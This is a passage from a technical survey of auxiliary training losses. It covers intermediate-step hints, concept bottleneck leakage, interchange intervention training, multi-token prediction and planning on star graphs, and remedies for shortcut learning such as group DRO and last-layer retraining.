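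Erasing the hidden state every four steps, while keeping the set of reached nodes, fixed five of the six networks. The error was triggered by an input that gave each node's number of neighbours. Raising this input made the error come sooner. In one network, the error came after 48 steps when the input was 1.6 and after 2 steps when it was 3.0. Holding the input at a typical value removed the error in all six networks. Breadth-first search does not need the number of neighbours, so these networks had learned a mechanism that used an unnecessary input. The hints had not ruled out this mechanism because nearly all the training graphs were at most five steps deep.

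Adding 200 densely connected graphs to the training data also fixed the problem. So did cutting the gradient between steps, which stopped the loss at one step from shaping the hidden state at earlier steps. None of the 23 networks trained this way failed, but the evidence for this fix is weaker (p = 0.03, or 0.16 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and it did not work for some other versions of the network.

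### Named concepts and leakage

Concept bottleneck models apply a similar restriction to ordinary prediction tasks. To identify a bird, for example, the model first predicts named concepts such as wing colour, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on identifying bird species and grading knee arthritis. When a person corrected wrong concepts while the model was in use, its answers improved substantially. Such corrections don't work in a network that predicts the concepts only as a side task, because changing those predictions doesn't affect the answer.

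The concepts may still carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model gives "red wings" a probability of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both predictions are accurate, but the second part of the model can use the difference between the probabilities to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower the model's scores.

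*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. A model that passed on probabilities still scored well, but when the researchers rounded each concept to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing. Rounding may not always be enough, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). For instance, a model could pass on information through its mistakes, by always predicting the wrong wing colour for a particular species.

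*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) describes three training methods, which differ in how easily extra information can leak through the concepts. In joint training, both parts of the model learn from the sum of the two losses, so the loss on the answer can push extra information into the concepts. In sequential training, the model learns the concepts first, and the second part then learns from the predicted values and can use whatever else they contain. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts, so it can't learn to decode information hidden in the predicted ones. Margeloiu and colleagues also traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it, so a model might predict "bone spurs" correctly without using the part of the input that shows them.

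A common measure of leakage compares the information about the answer Y in a predicted concept Ĉ with the information in the true concept C:

leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for the standard model and about 0.1 for two later designs, from one seed each. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002. The reason is that it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts are nearly free of leakage because the answer doesn't have to go through them, so a low score can't show that a model uses its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a source of leakage too.

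Some leakage can be worth tolerating, because the named concepts may not contain enough information to determine the answer, and a strict bottleneck then makes the model less accurate. *Promises and Pitfalls* suggests studying the leaked information to find useful concepts that the designers left out. But leakage defeats the purpose of a bottleneck meant to show how the model reaches its answer.

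### Readable and used

A loss on an intermediate quantity can make that quantity readable or make it used. Let h(x) be the activations at some site in the network for input x, and let V(x) be the correct value of the quantity. The usual auxiliary loss attaches a small output layer r and trains it to predict V:

L_read = Σₓ loss(r(h(x)), V(x))

In a feedforward network, this loss depends only on r and on the weights before the site. Its gradient with respect to all later weights is zero, so it can't directly train the later layers to use V. They may still start using V because it has become easy to use, as probably happened with the running values in multiplication.

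Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a loss that does. Interchange intervention training turns activation patching into a training method. The researchers first write a simple program that computes the answer by way of V. They run the network on two inputs, a base b and a source s, and copy the activations at the site from the source run into the base run. The network must then give the answer that the program gives for b when V has its value from s:

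L_use = Σ loss(network on b with h from s, program on b with V from s)

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. If the loss is zero on all pairs, the network's answer depends on V at that site exactly as the program's does. This also rules out a second copy of V elsewhere that still influences the answer, because that copy would keep its value from b and pull the answer away from the target.

They illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes AND. With inputs x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, its two units are

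u₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and u₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the output is True if u₁ + u₂ is above 1. All four answers are correct. One can also read x₁ from u₁ without error, since u₁ is at least 0.45 when x₁ = 1 and at most 0.05 when it is 0. Now take (0, 1) as the base, where u₂ = 0.5, and copy in u₁ = 0.45 from the source (1, 0). The units now represent two ones, so the output should be True, but the sum is only 0.95. Each unit contains a little of the other input, much like a leaking concept, and the network relies on it. Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong result. After one training update on the swap loss, all 32 were right, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs had not changed.

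### What the swap loss achieved

Geiger and colleagues tested both kinds of loss on images made of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Some digits never appeared in some positions during training, such as a 1 in the top right, but the test included such placements. The site for each digit was the matching quarter of an early layer. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the share of swaps after which the network's answer matched the program's.

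| Training | Answers, training | Answers, test | Swaps, training | Swaps, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Digits made readable | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within one position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps across positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Swaps across positions, digits made readable | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
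| New images made by swapping quarters | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Making the digits readable hardly changed how the network used them and did not improve its test score. Training with swaps within one position made the network use the digits, and it passed 99.5% of the swap tests on training images, but it still failed on unfamiliar images. It improved substantially only when the researchers also copied digits between positions, so that later layers received a 1 in the top right, which no training image contained. Swapping parts of the images themselves exposed the network to similar combinations and helped almost as much. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar inputs therefore seems to come from exposure to new combinations of digits, with a smaller contribution from intervening inside the network.

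In a second task, a network had to follow commands such as walking to a small red circle in a grid. On new combinations involving colour, a loss that made the intermediate quantities readable raised accuracy from 56% to 77%, and the swap loss raised it to 74%. The readability loss also raised the share of successful swaps from 44% to 68%, so making a quantity readable can lead a network to use it. The readability loss did not help on new combinations involving size, where accuracy was 39%, compared with 42% for ordinary training. The swap loss raised it to 66%, and the two losses together raised it to 75%.

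The clearest case of equal scores with different internals comes from a task in which BERT classified the logical relation between two sentences, with the relation between their verb phrases as the intermediate quantity. BERT answered almost perfectly after training on extra sentence pairs made by exchanging verb phrases, and also after training with the swap loss at the sixth layer or later. But swaps succeeded at a high rate only after training with the swap loss. Training on the extra pairs produced correct answers without making them depend on the verb-phrase relation at the chosen site.

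BERT might still have computed that relation at another site. The choice of site also matters for training. In the digit task, sites close to the output did not work, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different choices can give different results. For CLRS hints the choice would be easier, because the network already passes its predicted pointers from each step to the next. One could copy these pointers from one list's run into another's, use the algorithm to work out what the answer should become, and train the network to produce that answer.

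## Does predicting several tokens ahead make a model plan?

Supervising an algorithm's steps requires knowing the algorithm. Ordinary text provides extra training targets without requiring that knowledge, because a model learning to predict the next word could also learn to predict the words after it.

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones so far. For a text x₁, x₂, … the loss is

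L_next = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Multi-token prediction adds K output heads on top of the same network. Head k predicts the token k places beyond the next one, with its own loss Lₖ of the same form, and the total is

L = L_next + (λ/K) Σₖ Lₖ

The extra heads therefore add an auxiliary objective. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, reported that a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming test, and 17% more on another, than comparable next-token models. After training, engineers can discard the extra heads and let the model write one token at a time as usual, or keep them to speed up the model by drafting several tokens for it to check at once. According to Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and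 Kimi K3 all used multi-token prediction.

Many researchers also hope that predicting several tokens ahead teaches models to plan, which here means working out something about a later token in order to choose an earlier one.

### Following edges to the wrong end

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a very small planning problem, the star-graph task. Several paths of equal length lead from a central start node, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. The input lists the edges in random order, along with the start and the goal. Suppose the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0. The answer is 3, 6, 0.

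Only the choice between 7 and 6 requires planning. During training, the model predicts each node from the correct path so far, which is called teacher forcing. Once the input includes the 6, the model can find the edge that starts at 6 and copy the node at its other end. On longer paths, the same lookup gives every node except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

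The model could find the first node by working backwards from the goal, one edge at a time. But as with parity, a partly correct procedure hardly lowers the loss. The model could have learned the individual steps from predicting the later nodes, but it already predicts those by following edges forward.

The researchers trained a small GPT model, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a Transformer, on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as random guessing, which finds the right path half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Training the models that took less compute for up to 500 epochs did not help, so the failure was probably not due to slow grokking. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

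Two changes to the training helped. The first was to train the models to write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a lookup. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. The second was to replace the correct path in the input with placeholder tokens, so the models couldn't follow edges. Most then couldn't fit even the training graphs, but models solved the task on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

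### Adding one more token

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept teacher forcing and added output heads, using only the first head at test time. In runs of 100 epochs on graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs, while next-token models stayed at 50% however many graphs they trained on.

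The extra token might have helped only by making edge-following less useful. To test this, the researchers switched to binary trees, which fork at every node on the path, so knowing one node does not determine the next. Next-token models now improved with more data and parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. The extra loss therefore seems to make learning more efficient on the trees, whereas on the star graph models succeeded only with it. Comparing very large models on these trees would reveal little, because the number of possible problems is finite and a next-token model might memorise them all.

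Predicting several tokens ahead raised accuracy much more on 3-SAT than on Countdown, two harder puzzles. In 3-SAT, the model must choose true or false for each of seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%, and predicting two tokens made almost no difference.

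Other studies found larger gains on Countdown. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in accuracy from 33.1% to 57.3%, and *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 46.4% to 58.9%. The next-token scores vary much more across the three studies than the best multi-token scores do, so the benefit on this puzzle may depend largely on how well next-token training works in a given setup.

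### Finding the goal, then tracing one edge back

To see how an extra token could help, Huang and colleagues studied a two-layer Transformer with one attention head per layer on graphs with two paths of three nodes. In the example above, the input is the four edges followed by the goal and the start. The table shows what each position holds after the first layer has copied into it the token immediately to its left.

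| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The network writes its answer from position 10, where the first layer has copied the goal, 0. The second layer matches this 0 to the one at position 4, the end of the edge 6→0, and reads the 6 that the first layer copied there. The output is 6, the correct middle node. The goal also appears at position 9, but the node copied there is the last one in the edge list, which happens to be 6 in this example. The second layer therefore has to learn to ignore position 9.

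Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning. The first layer's attention at position 10 was sharply focused on the goal in the trained two-token network, but not in the next-token network, which failed at the task.

### A separate gradient for the first layer

At position 10, the main head has to predict 6 and the extra head has to predict 0. The extra head's answer is always one place to the left. In the simplified network, the extra head reads the first layer's output directly, so its gradient reaches the first layer without passing through the second layer. The first layer can therefore learn to look one place back while the second layer is still untrained. After that, the second layer only has to learn to match identical tokens. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

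With next-token training, the first layer's gradient passes through the second layer, which initially gives all ten positions equal weight. The middle node is never at position 9, so the loss for predicting it pushes the first layer's attention away from that position, even though the circuit needs it there.

The proof that multi-token training finds the circuit relies on several simplifications. The first layer can use only the distance between positions, not the tokens they hold. The extra loss initially trains the first layer alone until it converges, and then the first layer is frozen while the second learns to predict the middle node. In practice, both losses train all the layers at once. In a standard Transformer, the extra head also comes after all the layers, so it receives the first layer's output mixed with what the later layers add.

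The proof about next-token training is weaker. It gives the direction of the gradient only at the starting weights, and only for the loss on the middle node. Next-token training also includes a loss on the final node, the goal. In the same simplified setup, that loss would push the first layer towards position 9, because the goal is there. The two-layer network failed with next-token training in the experiments, but the proof doesn't fully explain why.

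The idealised circuit also solves only part of the task. To represent the next step, the proof replaces the 3 at position 10 with the 6 the network has just written. The first layer still copies the 0 from position 9, so the second layer finds 6 again and the network outputs 3, 6, 6. A network that writes the whole path correctly must do something more, perhaps following edges for the easy nodes.

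Huang and colleagues then trained a standard Transformer with eight layers on graphs with five paths of five nodes. With next-token training, it got 97% of the training graphs right but only 20% of the test graphs, the same as guessing. With three-token training, it got 100% of both. When choosing the first node, the three-token model attended mostly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mostly to the start, in layers 7 and 8.

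These patterns are averages over all the attention heads and 544 test graphs, and the researchers did not patch or ablate anything. The patterns fit reverse reasoning, but they also fit a network that explores each path forwards from the start, because it too would have to attend to the goal to know which path to choose. Patching could distinguish the two. If the model traces the path backwards, its activations should at some point encode the node just before the goal, and replacing that node with one from another path should change the first node the model outputs.

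### Solving the star graph without extra heads

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the star graph reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Several small changes to the data made the task learnable with the ordinary loss, including training on paths of different lengths and naming any node on the correct path as the target, instead of always the last. Both changes still allow the model to follow edges, so edge-following can't be the whole reason ordinary training fails.

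Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier versions of itself. Finding the first node on a five-node path requires several backward steps, and no other training target requires just one or two. Shorter paths and nearer targets supply those easier problems, as does predicting extra tokens. A head that predicts two nodes ahead can't simply look up one edge from the current node, but it can work back from the goal, which takes fewer steps as the model moves along the path.

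By this account, multi-token prediction helps for the same reason as the intermediate targets in the parity experiments, and planning may not be the hard part. In one of Frydenlund's tests, the models first had to list the first and last node of every path. They learned to identify both sets of nodes but usually couldn't match a first node to its last node, even though that only requires following edges, not choosing between paths. This training led to a solution in only 4 of 80 runs.

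None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to larger graphs. The study also made the problem somewhat easier by generating new graphs throughout training, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan used a fixed set. The results show that a model can learn to solve small star graphs through next-token training, but they don't show which training method is best for planning in general.

### Predicting the next internal state

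Teoh and colleagues looked further ahead in a different way, by training a model to predict its own activations. In next-latent prediction, a small extra network g receives the model's final-layer activations hₜ and the actual next token, and predicts the activations at the following position. The loss is

L = L_next + λ₁ D(g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ L_match

where D measures the distance between the predicted and actual activations, and L_match compares the token probabilities that each would produce.

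If the model predicted both the next token and the next activations perfectly, its current activations, hₜ, would contain everything in the earlier text that helps to predict the rest. The proof starts from hₜ, which gives the probabilities of the next token. Together, hₜ and that token give the next activations, and the same two steps repeat to the end of the text. Multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee this, because its heads cover only a fixed number of tokens.

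The researchers trained models on short stories, then fitted linear probes to their activations to predict the token 1 to 20 places ahead. Multi-token models did clearly worse than the ordinary model on the next token, and their results worsened rapidly with distance. Next-latent models matched the ordinary model on the next token and did best on distant ones. After training on 200,000 examples, they also solved nearly all star graphs of three different shapes, while the multi-token models did not. Predicting extra tokens may need more data to have this effect, since Huang and colleagues reported perfect accuracy with 500,000 examples, though only on graphs with two short paths.

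The same paper also contains some of the best evidence that multi-token prediction changes what a model learns. The researchers trained models on sequences of turns from taxi routes through Manhattan. On familiar kinds of routes, every model always chose a legal turn. The researchers then asked for routes between new pairs of places and replaced three quarters of the models' moves with random detours. The multi-token model completed 95% of these routes legally, compared with 85% for the next-token model. Its activations varied along about 58 effective dimensions, compared with 160 for the next-token model, which suggests a more compact representation of the city.

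These results point to a change of mechanism. But the multi-token model was no better on another test, which measured how often a model continues the same way after two routes to the same place. It did so 64% of the time, compared with 65% for the next-token model, so predicting extra tokens did not give it a consistently better map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) predicts from theory that multi-token training draws together internal states that share a future, but can also create links to states that never occurred in training, just because they lead to the same target.

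Some of the harm to next-token prediction may be avoidable. Let p be an extra head's probabilities for some token, q the probabilities that the model assigns to the same token later, after it has read the text in between, and x the token that actually occurs, written as a probability of 1. Teoh splits the error that drives the extra head's gradient into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

One part of the extra head's training signal trains it to match the model's own later prediction. The other part depends on which token happened to occur and adds mostly noise. When Teoh removed this second part from the gradient to the shared network, next-token prediction improved at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

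### Measuring plans inside the network

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure planning directly in models trained with each objective. They trained a separate network to compress a large set of activations into a single code. They used it to encode everything the model had computed before its answer, as well as its final-layer activations at each later token, and then calculated the mutual information between the first code and the later ones. If the first code shares a lot of information with the later ones, the model may have worked out part of its answer in advance.

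On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens, and multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly. When the models had to find paths through graphs, the information stayed high for later nodes under both objectives. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, which might mean the models work backwards from the goal. Next-token models showed the same pattern, so training to predict extra tokens doesn't seem necessary for this kind of computation.

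The graphs also had two correct paths and one decoy. For problems the model solved, the researchers measured how much information its early activations contained about the correct path it did not choose, and divided this by the same measure for the decoy. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model kept track of the other correct path.

| | Next-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short paths | 92% | 88% |
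| Ratio, short paths | 7.60 | 6.29 |
| Accuracy, long paths | 60% | 85% |
| Ratio, long paths | 1.45 | 1.82 |

Multi-token training helped considerably on long paths but not on short ones, and in both cases the model with the higher accuracy also had the higher ratio. The ratio may therefore reflect how well a model has learned the task more than which objective it was trained on. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent differences between the objectives across their experiments. Their method averages over many inputs and discards much of the detail in the activations, so two different algorithms could produce similar values. It also can't show whether a model uses the measured information.

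### Larger language models

Gains in general language models have so far been uneven, despite the star-graph results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) notes that multi-token prediction doesn't seem to improve results on standard language tests. Even when models have to write out answers, it harms smaller models and begins to help only above one to three billion parameters. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests was 58.8% with next-token training, 58.7% with multi-token training and 59.2% with the best next-latent version. They compared these larger models only on scores and speed, and did not repeat the probes they had used on the story models.

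Czinczoll and colleagues did look inside models of about this size. They trained models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters using several objectives, then fitted linear probes to the final-layer activations. Multi-token models generally held more information about later tokens but predicted the next one less well. The researchers expressed this trade-off as

cost = (increase in next-token loss) / (gain in accuracy on later tokens)

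The paper's own method, which predicts the model's activations several steps ahead without using the tokens in between, had the lowest overhead. It also roughly matched ordinary training on general language tests, while the token-based methods did worse.

As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the added information. The Countdown results come closer, because each equation limits what the model can still reach, and multi-token models more often kept the target reachable as they worked through the equations. This difference in behaviour looks like planning but doesn't reveal the computation behind it.

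Published comparisons of large pretrained models seem to report only scores and probes, without using patching or ablation to compare the mechanisms. Gloeckle and colleagues could have made such a comparison, because they trained 13-billion-parameter models with both next-token and multi-token prediction. They did find that multi-token prediction favours induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but only in experiments on small algorithmic tasks.

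## Do auxiliary losses stop models relying on shortcuts?

Some added losses are meant to keep a network from relying on shortcuts, a problem known as shortcut learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a standard test for this problem, called Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

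| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Since average accuracy hides such failures, researchers also report

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

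### Penalising the use of part of an image

If someone can mark the parts of an input that a network should ignore, a loss can penalise its sensitivity to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set A = 1 for each marked pixel and A = 0 elsewhere, then added the term

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)²

where x_nd is pixel d of example n and p_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the log probabilities. In the two-weight model, the same kind of penalty on sensitivity to x₂ is exactly λw₂², the term that shifted the solution towards x₁.

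Their first test used tiny coloured images that two rules classify equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. When the researchers marked the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. Marking about 5% of the training images was enough, or only 50 images if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

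A second test, Decoy MNIST, added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in testing it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When the squares were marked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same kind of network scored on digits without squares.

More coverage of rare examples can't explain this improvement, because the training data contained no image in which the square was misleading. General regularisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect depended on which pixels the researchers marked. In the coloured images, marking everything except the corners left the corner rule in place but cut the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. Depending on the marks, the same formula either made the usual rule easier to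 learn or replaced it with a different rule.

The evidence for which rule a network used in the coloured images is less direct, because it comes from the same sensitivities that the loss trains. A network can also have low sensitivity to small changes in a pixel and still respond to large ones. But when the researchers penalised both rules, accuracy fell to chance, which suggests that the penalty did block the rules. They caution that this penalty was so strong that the accuracy figure may be misleading.

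The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows that even when the shortcut is known, information from it can survive regularisation inside a model's named concepts, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck, and the model can still use it.

### Training on the worst group

Another remedy changes how training combines the main loss across examples. In an ordinary average, the 56 waterbirds on land count for about 1% of the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises

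the largest value, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

so those 56 images determine the loss whenever they are the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this works well only if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
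| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the usual settings, both networks fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little to correct. The task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Both methods scored 41.1% on it under the usual settings. With the strong penalty, ordinary training scored 37.8% and group DRO scored 86.7%.

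Regularisation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. Used by itself, it made the shortcut problem worse, because a network that can't fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups at the expense of the small ones. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves that, under certain conditions, a linear model's reliance on a misleading feature grows with the ridge penalty up to a point, and that the penalty with the best ordinary test loss lies within that range.

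### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary networks already have most of the features they need. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) instead argues that group DRO works because it promotes the learning of features that hold across groups. On that view, the results above might suggest that group DRO teaches a network to recognise birds better.

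The last layer of a classifier multiplies the final activations h(x) by a matrix W to get a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze the layers that produce h(x), and discarded W. They then fitted a new W on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. The table compares worst-group accuracies. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

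| | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Another experiment helps explain why a new last layer is enough. In a version of Waterbirds, an ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but on birds against plain grey it reached 93.7%. A network trained with balanced backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94% on grey, although its worst-group accuracy on the normal test was 38.4%. The class scores were also roughly additive:

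score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird) + score

An ordinary network thus recognises the bird but also adds evidence from the background, and retraining W can reduce that second term.

This counts as a change of mechanism because the answer depends less on the background. But the change can occur entirely in the last step, while the computation before it stays the same.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether group DRO also improves the earlier layers. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method designed for group robustness kept an advantage of more than one or two points after this step. Retraining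 also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, except on a dataset of satellite images whose test images came from later years, so in most cases these networks had already learned a nearly optimal last layer.

The results for weight decay were similar. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting. After their last layers were retrained, these networks had the highest worst-group accuracy.

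### How far the claim about features goes

A retrained last layer is a linear probe for the correct label, so equal scores mean that the label is equally easy to read from both networks. The networks could still compute it differently, and one might have lost information about the background that the other kept. Because Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, a researcher could run each network on the same bird over land and over water, copy activations between the two runs layer by layer, and find where the background stops affecting the answer.

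Waterbirds is also a poor test of whether training changes features. Izmailov and colleagues trained only a new last layer on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and reached 88.2%. A larger network reached 94.0% in the same way, and training all its layers raised that only to 94.3%. Because the pretrained features are already good enough, a group loss can add little. Training did improve the earlier layers on the other image datasets, so the comparisons there are more informative, but they also started from pretrained networks.

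Kirichenko and colleagues also trained some networks from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a more complicated picture below. When the digit matched the correct class in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images where the two halves conflicted. A new last layer could still recover the class from the lower picture when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart than 0 and 1.

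Another limit appears when shape and texture conflict, where an ordinary ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the earlier layers do seem to matter in this case.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the explanation for why retraining helps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, they varied the balance between groups in both stages while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. An ordinary network trained from the start on data with the same balance generally did about as well as a retrained one. The benefit therefore came mostly from seeing more counterexamples relative to typical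 examples, rather than from training in two stages. This result does not contradict the claim that imbalanced data can produce good features.

Other studies are less favourable to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but still leave the model susceptible to misleading correlations. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used training sets of around 800 images, group DRO generally did better than last-layer retraining. Both methods had the same number of minority examples, but group DRO could use the whole training set, so the difference might come from better features or from more data.

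The original finding has nevertheless held up well enough that researchers still build on it. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) assumes that frozen ordinary features often contain enough information for the task. By contrast, *BiasFlow* (2026) regularises the earlier layers directly, on the grounds that they can still encode a shortcut after the classifier becomes more robust.

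### Side tasks and a few hundred counterexamples

Training on related tasks can improve robustness even when no one has identified the shortcut or labelled groups. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on a target task and several side tasks at once in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. The tasks shared all of BERT but had separate output layers, and the total loss was the unweighted sum of their losses.

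In one target task, the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, and word overlap was the shortcut. Side tasks raised accuracy on HANS, a test in which overlap is misleading, from 62.5% to 68.2%. In the other target task, the network judged whether two questions mean the same thing. A network that relies on shared words would wrongly match "Is Rome bigger than Paris?" with "Is Paris bigger than Rome?". Side tasks raised accuracy on PAWS, a test with such pairs, from 36.1% to 45.9%. Scores on ordinary test examples hardly changed.

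To find the cause, the researchers looked at the rare training examples that contradict the shortcut. The 364,000 question pairs included only about 250 that used exactly the same words but differed in meaning. Removing 228 of these cut the jointly trained network's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs cut it only to 44.3%. In the side task, however, removing 727 counterexamples had about the same effect as removing random examples.

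Tu and colleagues concluded that side tasks mainly help a network learn more from the counterexamples in its target data. The comparison probably overstates this somewhat, because the 36.1% baseline came from a network trained on all the counterexamples. Without them, that network might have scored lower too, and the side tasks would then account for more of the gain.

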